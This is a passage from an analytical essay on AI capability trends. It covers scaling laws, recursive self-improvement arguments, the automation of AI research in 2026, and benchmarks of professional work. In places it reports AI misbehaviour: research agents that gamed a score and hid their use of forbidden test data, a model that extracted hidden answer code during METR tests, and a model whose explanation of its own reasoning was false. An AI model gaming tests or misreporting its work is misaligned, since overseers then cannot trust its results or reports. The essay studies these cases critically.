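N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Their large model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Ten times the parameters and data would take about a hundred times as much computing and lower the loss to 1.81. No increase in parameters or data would bring it below 1.69, which represents how unpredictable text is even to a perfect predictor. Researchers at Epoch AI later found problems with the fit and got different constants for the same formula. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) still treats the formula as the basic model of how the first stage of training scales. It adds that scaling laws for the trial-and-error stage remain largely unpublished.

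The loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, so nobody can tell from it which abilities a model will have. A slightly lower loss might come from better punctuation or from a new ability to add. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets each digit right half the time, independently, the whole number will be right about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% accuracy per digit, it will be right 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. The score seems to jump although the underlying skill improves steadily. Measuring that skill can help builders forecast the score, but only if they know beforehand which skill to measure.

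A company that pays for a larger model has a good idea of how well the model will predict text, but a much poorer idea of what it will be able to do. The model may gain abilities that nobody planned, but its builders can't count on getting a particular one.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the study of learning by trial and error), argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but the programs later lost to ones that used search and learning, which are general methods, and far more computing. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.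 He thought the contents of minds were far too complex for anyone to write down, so builders should supply only methods that can find such complexity.

If Sutton is right, the limits of human understanding matter less as computing gets cheaper. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that human ingenuity was still needed, but in different parts of the work. Programs that recognise images work well partly because people designed networks that treat a cat in the corner of a picture like a cat in the middle, and collected and labelled the pictures. Language models are a mixed case, since they use enormous amounts of computing but learn from what people have written. Sutton suggested in a 2025 interview that systems which learn from their own experience might eventually overtake language models.

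Brooks's point is correct, but people only need enough ingenuity to design a network that can learn to recognise cats, which is a much smaller job than describing a cat in terms of pixels.

### How much of a trained model researchers can explain

Engineers can look up every parameter of a model they have trained, but they usually can't say what the parameters mean. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out.

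In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's AI models. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the network and traced how its internal features affected each other. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated roughly how large the sum was while another computed its last digit, 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school, which did not match the process they had traced.

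The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on short prompts it captured only part of the computation, and working through a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours. In the same month, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into readable features, did worse than much simpler methods at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. By the end of 2025 the DeepMind team had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving narrower practical problems. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic warned in September 2026 that as AI does more of the development of AI, people could find the resulting systems harder to understand or control.

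Engineers have built machines that translate, write programs and hold conversations, but they can explain only fragments of how the machines do these things. This refutes the general claim that people can't make what they don't understand. Because their understanding is so limited, engineers have to find faults mostly by testing, and tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include.

### When nobody has a good test

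Training works only where builders have a usable signal of success. They can check the taxi program against past fares and the language model against the actual next word. They have no such check for a decision like moving an elderly parent into a care home, because the family will never find out how the other choice would have turned out.

Where such a test is missing, builders often use human ratings instead. Training then favours answers that raters approve of, which aren't always correct. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with programming problems and questions about long texts. After training on human feedback, their models got better at convincing evaluators who had only a few minutes per answer, but not at the tasks themselves. The evaluators approved wrong answers more often than before, so training was again limited by human ability, in this case the ability to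 judge answers.

Checking also takes time, even when people can do it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. If writing a program takes 80% of the time and reviewing it takes 20%, making the writing instantaneous would make the whole job only five times faster.

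Machines can do some of the checking too, but then somebody has to check those machines. For a mathematical proof in a formal language, people can rely on a small checking program that they can inspect line by line. When the machine gives a family advice about a care home, people ultimately have to judge whether the advice was good.

But many activities do have good tests, including much of the work of building AI. An engineer or a machine can change a training method, run it, and see whether the loss goes down.

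### Machines that design machines

If machines can design other machines, human limits matter only until machines take over the design work. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic form of this argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

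Good's definition assumes a machine that already surpasses people at everything, so his argument can't explain how people would get that far. Chalmers needs only a machine somewhat more intelligent than the people who designed it. His crucial assumption is the proportionality thesis: a machine that is more intelligent by some percentage is better at designing intelligent machines by at least the same percentage. Gains of 10% would then keep compounding. He acknowledges that returns might diminish instead, with a 10% gain leading to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The difference is enormous:

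| Generation | Level if every gain is 10% | Level if gains halve each time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.155 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 |

If the first generation of machines brings a 10% gain and each later gain is half the previous one, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, because the product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … stays below about 1.214. If the gains shrink more slowly, as 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, with the nth gain equal to 10% divided by n, performance rises without limit but takes more than 600 generations to double.

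Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he thinks a 10% gain is more likely to bring breakthroughs that lead to a larger one. He also thinks speed could make up for some of the loss. Suppose programs design computer chips and double the chips' speed every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two years, but the programs then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, their speed would become infinite within four years. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop this well before infinity. So would anything that doesn't speed up along with the programs, such as the construction of a chip factory.

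"Proportionate" also has no fixed meaning without a scale. If each machine scores ten times as much as the last on one scale, it scores only one point more on the base-10 logarithm of that scale. Chalmers concedes that such a rescaling can make his argument fail. He therefore restricts it to measures that match people's intuitions about intelligence, but those intuitions are vague about anything more intelligent than a human.

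### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but rejects the idea of runaway growth, in which they would then improve themselves quickly for long enough to leave people far behind. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

His main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find, and artificial researchers would face the same problem. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish near the surface are caught first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014,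 but research productivity in the industry fell by a factor of eighteen, and companies compensated with far more people and money.

Bottlenecks are another reason. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the rest can't speed up, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Physical limits also apply, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

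Thorstad thinks Chalmers's evidence for proportionality, a comparison of Turing with an average person, is too weak to overcome these doubts. He objects that it is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that it confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

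These objections to the Turing example are convincing, but Thorstad's argument from performance measures is weaker. He cites a survey which found that exponential increases in computing had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. But the survey measured chess and Go with Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure that does grow exponentially, and METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has since produced one. It measures the length of a task, usually in software, by how long human experts take to complete it. In 2025 it reported that the length of the tasks the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every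 seven months since 2019. Whether a system that handles tasks twice as long is twice as intelligent again depends on the scale used.

Thorstad also argues against a much stronger claim than full replacement. He denies that machines will become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but a machine can take over an activity without being any better at it than people. He allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Even the series that levels off at 21% would pass the best humans if it started close to their level. The bottlenecks he describes are a bigger problem for full replacement, because machines that design better machines still need materials, energy and time to build them.

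### How much AI research machines did in 2026

Since about 2025, AI systems have done a growing share of the work of building their successors. Most of the evidence for this comes from the companies that make them. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the information these companies release as patchy and voluntary. It concludes that existing evidence isn't good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

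Anthropic published an index of its own research and development in September 2026. It uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports that 26% of the work was at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI does large pieces of work under close human direction. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

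The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at these figures. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree with 542 nodes. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Anthropic is thus reporting on its own product, using ratings made by that product. Even if the ratings are accurate, they don't measure Claude's share of progress, because the quarter of tasks it leads may be easier than the rest.

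Anthropic's claims about speed are more modest. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Staff had earlier estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Both can be true if people write code four times as fast but progress also depends on other things. People are also poor judges of such effects. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic risk report on models up to Claude Opus 4.6, METR cites its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI does all of it.

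OpenAI reports that its researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but it considers such figures hard to interpret. As machines take over the tasks easiest to automate, the remaining tasks take up more of the researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. Computing capacity may also become a tighter constraint.

### Research with and without a score

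Two studies from the summer of 2026 help show which kinds of research machines can do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in smaller language models, including stating falsehoods under pressure and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and get a score. It could also see what the other agents had tried. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five tests, so a method that left any one of them unimproved scored zero.

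The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, the researchers collected ideas from 28 people with AI safety experience, who each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Two of the three authors also have ties to Anthropic, which makes the agents. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers, so being able to make 150 attempts is a real advantage.

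In the same study, when the agents could improve their score on only one benchmark, the results didn't carry over to others. Monitoring caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others hid their use of forbidden test data.

The other study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), tested agents on questions with no score to improve. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and authors may be hard on someone who approaches their question differently. Still, the contrast with the first study is what one would expect if machines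 do best where they can measure their own success.

AI models may, however, be getting better at judging which idea to pursue. Anthropic tested whether its models could choose better next steps in research than its staff had. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. This is another self-reported figure, and choosing the next step in a project that people have already set up is easier than choosing the project.

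### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Good thought that machines able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues show why that doesn't follow. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any increase in outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips for training. In their model this happens if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1

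Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. If the product is below 1, each round of improvement contributes less than the one before, and progress slows unless people keep adding resources. This is a measurable form of the proportionality thesis.

They estimate the return to research as 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms had both been roughly tripling every year. They use 6.5 for the response of capability to algorithms, measuring capability with an index compiled by Epoch AI. The remaining factor then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make research more than about 15% more productive.

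The best Claude model in their comparison scores 16 points higher than one released in February 2025. If the staff estimate of a fourfold productivity gain is right, which they consider very likely too high, each point raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach the threshold, so by this calculation progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

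The result is fragile because the inputs are uncertain. In one estimate they cite, algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three. With everything else unchanged, the threshold would then drop to about 7% a point, and 9% would exceed it. But if Anthropic's research as a whole is less than twice as fast, as the company says, each point was worth less than 4.5%, below either threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the value of a point to keep rising, since recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

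A machine that generates a hundred times as many research ideas could still run short of chips, because it has to test those ideas. By one estimate, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to begin with narrow abilities than with broad ones. It would start in fields such as software, games and mathematics, where a machine can check its own results quickly. Abilities that are harder to test might improve much more slowly, unless the machines also find better ways to test them or ways to learn from far fewer examples.

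## How much human activity machines can perform in 2026

By late 2026, machines had come closest to the best humans in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check much of the work. They usually failed to produce work a client would accept on ordinary commissions, such as redesigning a ring or drawing a floor plan. Few tests cover physical work or caring for people, although these take up much of human life.

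### Mathematics and science

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test AI models. A problem in its hardest tier can take a specialist weeks, but each has a definite answer that a computer can check. In mid-2025 the best models solved about 5% of that tier. In September 2026, OpenAI announced its flagship model in *GPT-6 Astra* and reported a score of 98%.

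The test supplies the questions, though, and accepts a correct answer without a proof. Unsolved problems are a stricter test, because nobody has an answer to compare with and the solution has to convince other mathematicians. OpenAI says Astra has helped to solve some long-standing ones. Such claims need checking, because in October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, when it had only found published solutions that the keeper of the problem list didn't know about. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and a proof-writing program called Aristotle did produce a proof for another Erdős problem with little human help, and a computer checked it line by line. Mathematicians who searched the literature found similar results but not the same one.

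In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins that laboratories had measured but not yet published, often about as accurately as the measurements themselves. It took over one difficult step in biology, but biologists still have to decide which proteins matter and find out what they do. Kirgis and colleagues found that AI agents did less well on whole research questions.

### Long tasks on a computer

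METR calls the length of task that a model completes half the time the model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation estimates it by fitting an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the model's successes and failures, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and k is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. A model with a four-hour horizon therefore still fails some tasks that a person can do in less than four hours.

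The estimate also depends on which tasks METR uses. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 17-fold at the new rate, compared with about 10-fold at the old one.

Better models are harder to measure because METR needs tasks that a model often fails to find the task length at which it fails half the time. Experts may have to spend days or weeks on each task to show how long it takes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee guessed that the horizon for software tasks would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, and thought colleagues might struggle to make tasks that could measure it. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks,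 including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about concepts.

Some models also cheat. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate code that revealed information about the hidden tests. Its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts, which took some skill, but not the skill the tasks were supposed to measure.

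In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

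Models with this weakness still speed up AI research, perhaps because people can supply the missing judgment. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

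Real tasks may also be harder than test tasks of the same length. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He argues that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than METR's chart suggests. Inside OpenAI, the length of task AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. Naam thinks the gap exists because test designers need tasks that a program can score, and these have clearer goals than most real work. His data cover research at AI companies, so they don't show how large the gap is in other jobs.

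### Complete paid projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can finish whole jobs of the kind that clients pay for. Its 240 projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers on Upwork, include animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. The professionals had spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project, and the median price was $200.

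In Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an AI agent receives a client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Three human evaluators compare each project with a professional's version and decide by majority whether it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, so that a reasonable client would accept it. Agreement among evaluators is about 94%. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

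When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is 38 of the 240 projects. Scale AI's leaderboard has no score for later models such as GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone. Fable 5's version looked much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded, and a professional would not have delivered the design. In another project, GPT-5.5 had to build a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and produce realistic pictures from it. Its picture looked good because GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, but the 3D model was misshapen.

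An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched the human pass rate for older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. It ranked models in roughly the right order but greatly overestimated the new ones.

Some of the rise in the automation rate came from better test conditions. Agents originally had one hour per project. They now have up to 24 hours, more than thirty professional applications, and a second AI that criticises the work before they submit it. But *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 already had the extra time and software when it scored only about 4%, so newer models must account for much of the improvement since then.

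Brand and Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, compare the index with two other tests of professional work, OpenAI's GDPval and Mercor's APEX-Agents.

| | RLI | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 projects, nearly all real commissions and mostly multimedia | 480 tasks devised by bankers, consultants and lawyers | 1,320 tasks devised by experts in 44 occupations, mostly research and writing |
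| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Who judges | Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's | An AI checks the answer against a list of facts | Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

The 74% on GDPval means that experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work to the human's in 60% of comparisons and called it a tie in another 14%. RLI also uses expert comparisons, so grading probably doesn't explain most of the gap between 4% and 74%. Brand and Burnham suggest two other reasons, RLI's longer projects and models' general weakness with images, sound and video. The second is more convincing, because the Center for AI Safety found that success on RLI doesn't fall as projects get longer. Models can do some work in minutes that takes a person hours, such as coding, yet fail at jobs that a professional does quickly,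 such as transcribing music, so a time horizon doesn't work as a measure of freelance work in general.

A score of 74% doesn't mean that AI can do 74% of the work in those 44 occupations, because every GDPval task comes with the information needed to complete it, and the model delivers its work without asking questions or responding to feedback. Employees often have to find out what a client wants and track down information that colleagues hold. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to lead to people spending more time delegating and checking work, rather than to their jobs being eliminated. OpenAI has since made a second version with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the November model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, but that gain doesn't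 show how close the model's work is to a professional's.

Other recent tests are harder. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, November 2026) introduced a benchmark for eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law, on which the best model scored 12%. According to Tamindir's Turkish report *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), agents had up to eight hours per task, and in finance they had to find what they needed among thousands of files. Every model scored zero in law, and all but one scored zero in finance. Safety filters lowered some scores in other fields by blocking work on cybersecurity or biology. The leading models do much better on Agents' Last Exam, a set of 122 long professional tasks with verifiable outcomes, where the best pass rate is 45.9% (Snorkel AI, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*).

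The gap between 12% and 45.9% is mostly due to the tests, since several of the same models are near the top of both lists. Benchmark designers want tests hard enough to distinguish between the latest models, so a score is useful for comparing models on one test, but it doesn't measure what share of professional work machines can do.

### Physical work

All these tests leave out manual work. Machines have already taken over some of it, although Moravec's paradox implies that they should be worse at it. Waymo runs taxis without drivers in several American cities. In a 2025 study covering 56.7 million miles, its researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same areas. This is close to the comparison Rapaport recommended, but the study was not independent. Waymo also maps each city in detail before its cars carry passengers there,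 and the cars can get advice from remote staff.

A home robot can't rely on a detailed map, because people leave things in different places every day. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5 on robots in homes that weren't in its training data. The robots could put dishes in a sink or tidy a bedroom, though they sometimes failed. The company gave partial credit for each step they completed. After training in about a hundred different environments, the model did nearly as well in a new environment as a model that had trained in that environment. This is evidence that robots can learn skills that carry over to unfamiliar homes.

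Longer chores were much harder. In a competition Stanford researchers organised later that year, programs controlled a simulated robot through fifty household activities. The winning team scored 26%, even with partial credit. Robots have probably improved since then. But tidying and washing up are also more forgiving than work such as helping a frail patient out of bed, because a robot can pick up a dropped shirt but must never drop a patient.

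### Teaching, care and persuasion

RLI excludes tutoring and customer service because they require contact with the client. Evidence on such work comes mainly from experiments with students, patients and volunteers.

In 2025 Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard reported that 194 physics students learned about twice as much from an AI tutor as from a class with active exercises, and in less time. The researchers tested the students straight after the lesson, and had given the tutor worked solutions in advance. Without such preparation, AI can harm learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different ways to practise mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam that they took without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided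 this harm. Neither experiment tested whether AI could keep a class of unmotivated teenagers working for a year.

In the best-known trial of an AI therapist, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth tested a chatbot called Therabot with 210 adults in 2025. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in those who used the chatbot, considerably more than in those on a waiting list. The trial didn't compare the chatbot with human therapists, and staff monitored the conversations in case someone was in danger.

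Results are clearer for persuasion because researchers can ask people what they think before and after a conversation. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had volunteers debate either another person or GPT-4, a model from 2023. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where human and machine weren't equally persuasive. Without these facts, it did about as well as people. The debates were short and between strangers, so they can't measure the effect of years of trust, which a doctor may rely on to persuade a patient to stop drinking.

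### Whether the tests can be trusted

Landgrebe and Smith argue that benchmark scores are poor evidence of general ability. Test questions and answers often end up in training data, which is known as contamination. In one study, commercial models could guess an answer option that the researchers had hidden, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the question before. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method of detecting contamination works consistently. Developers may also optimise for the test, which stops it being a good measure of ability (Goodhart's law). Some tried many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and published only the best result.

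Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which a model fixes real faults in open-source software. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on the test. The company had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed to solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

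Remembering the solutions raises a model's score, while bad tests that reject correct solutions lower it. The audit covered only difficult problems, so the 59.4% it found to be flawed isn't the rate for the whole test. Those flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the 500 on the test. If all of them rejected correct solutions, a good programmer who had never seen the answers could score no more than about 84%. The top models scored around 80%, and nobody can tell from that figure how much was due to skill rather than memory.

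The objection is weaker for some results. A model that proves something for the first time can't have memorised the proof, although it may have combined ideas from existing papers. RLI keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, and people judge the results. Landgrebe and Smith's criticism of tests that reward persuasive writing hardly applies when an evaluator checks a 3D model for missing walls.

ARC-AGI-3 is designed to measure how well a system learns something new. Its abstract games come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used its actions more efficiently than the human standard on 96% of the levels. The 99.9% score depended on special software around the model, which rival developers can't use. With the test's neutral software, Astra scored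 62.7%.

Even a score of 62.7% on unfamiliar games is hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines won't be able to cope with what isn't in their training material. They could reply that a closed game with fixed rules is nothing like the open environments they have in mind. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, makes a similar point and says that a near-perfect score doesn't prove a system has general intelligence.

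The results least vulnerable to the objection include both new mathematics and a pass rate of 15.8% on freelance projects. Contamination can't explain why models are good at new mathematics and poor at freelance projects. Landgrebe and Smith themselves accept that a flawed test doesn't show that an ability is absent, and that models continue to improve on tests designed to resist contamination. Their claim that general intelligence is impossible for machines rests on their argument about non-ergodic processes, and the audits provide no evidence for that argument.

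### What AI researchers expect

Forecasts by AI researchers depend heavily on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave an even chance that machines could perform every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, points out that just a year earlier those dates had been 2060 and 2164.

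One possible reason for the 69-year gap is that some respondents were predicting adoption, as Grace and colleagues guess. RAND describes full automation of labour as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. If specialists read the question this way, some respondents may have too.

The order of the questions may also have mattered. The survey asked people in the occupations group about several particular jobs, and then about a job they expected to be among the last automated, before asking about all occupations. Someone who has just thought about a job that is hard to automate may well give a later date for the whole list. Small changes in wording could account for part of the 69-year difference, but Sarma and colleagues say such changes typically shift estimates by only 10 to 15 years.

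The gap is also much smaller for low probabilities. Respondents gave a 10% chance to machines outperforming people at every task by 2027, and to full automation of occupations by 2037. They may have agreed that rapid progress was possible but disagreed about how long the last few jobs would take to automate. Neither date is a reliable prediction, because nobody has a record of successfully forecasting this sort of event, and a forecast that moves by decades in a year is sensitive to recent news.

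According to Sarma and colleagues, estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus of when AI will reach specified levels of AGI also fell, from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even for definitions that include robotics. These definitions require a system to pass particular tests, so a system could meet them while people still do plenty of work that machines can't.

### What rising scores show about "all"

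A rising score gives some reason to expect that machines will soon do more work like that in the test. On RLI, the odds of success rose from about 1:39 to about 1:5 in eight months, a little more than a sevenfold increase. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the score would pass 50% after another seven months and 99% after about two years, but it would never reach 100%. Rapid progress on most tasks can therefore coexist with some tasks staying out of reach for much longer. This calculation isn't a forecast, since part of the rise came from better test conditions.

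Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index (RLI) would not prove that AI can complete every project of the kind it tests. If an AI completed all 240 projects, and they were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than about one in eighty similar projects, which would be an excellent record for a freelancer. The projects are also not a random sample of what people do, since RLI leaves out physical work, contact with clients, and work whose results take months to judge.

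Progress on a test is stronger evidence of progress in untested activities when they need the same abilities. Better language models can help with tutoring and legal research as well as programming, because all three involve understanding and writing text. There is much less reason to expect these models to help a robot turn a patient in bed, and researchers would need to test the robot to find out.

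It is equally hard to use current failures to refute the claim that AI will replace all human activities. Models that score zero on today's law tasks may pass them next year, as happened with the hardest FrontierMath problems. A low score doesn't show that no later machine could do an activity or that people would keep it for themselves, and one would need to show one or the other to conclude that the activity will always stay with people.

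## Why people might still do what machines do better

Even if machines become better than the best humans at everything, people might keep some activities for reasons other than ability. Nobody else may count as doing them, or customers might prefer a human. Machines might also be more valuable in other uses, and people might refuse to build or use them. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do*, observers of technology have usually looked instead for activities that machines do badly. An influential 2003 economics paper, for example, argued that machines could perform "routine" tasks, which rely on explicit knowledge. Machine learning has since taken over many tasks whose steps nobody can spell out.

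### Activities that depend on who does them

A car can cover the distance of a marathon in under an hour, but a runner who took one to the finish line would not have run the marathon. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and the car removes the obstacle. For other activities, one can ask whether a machine would do the activity badly or would be doing a different activity.

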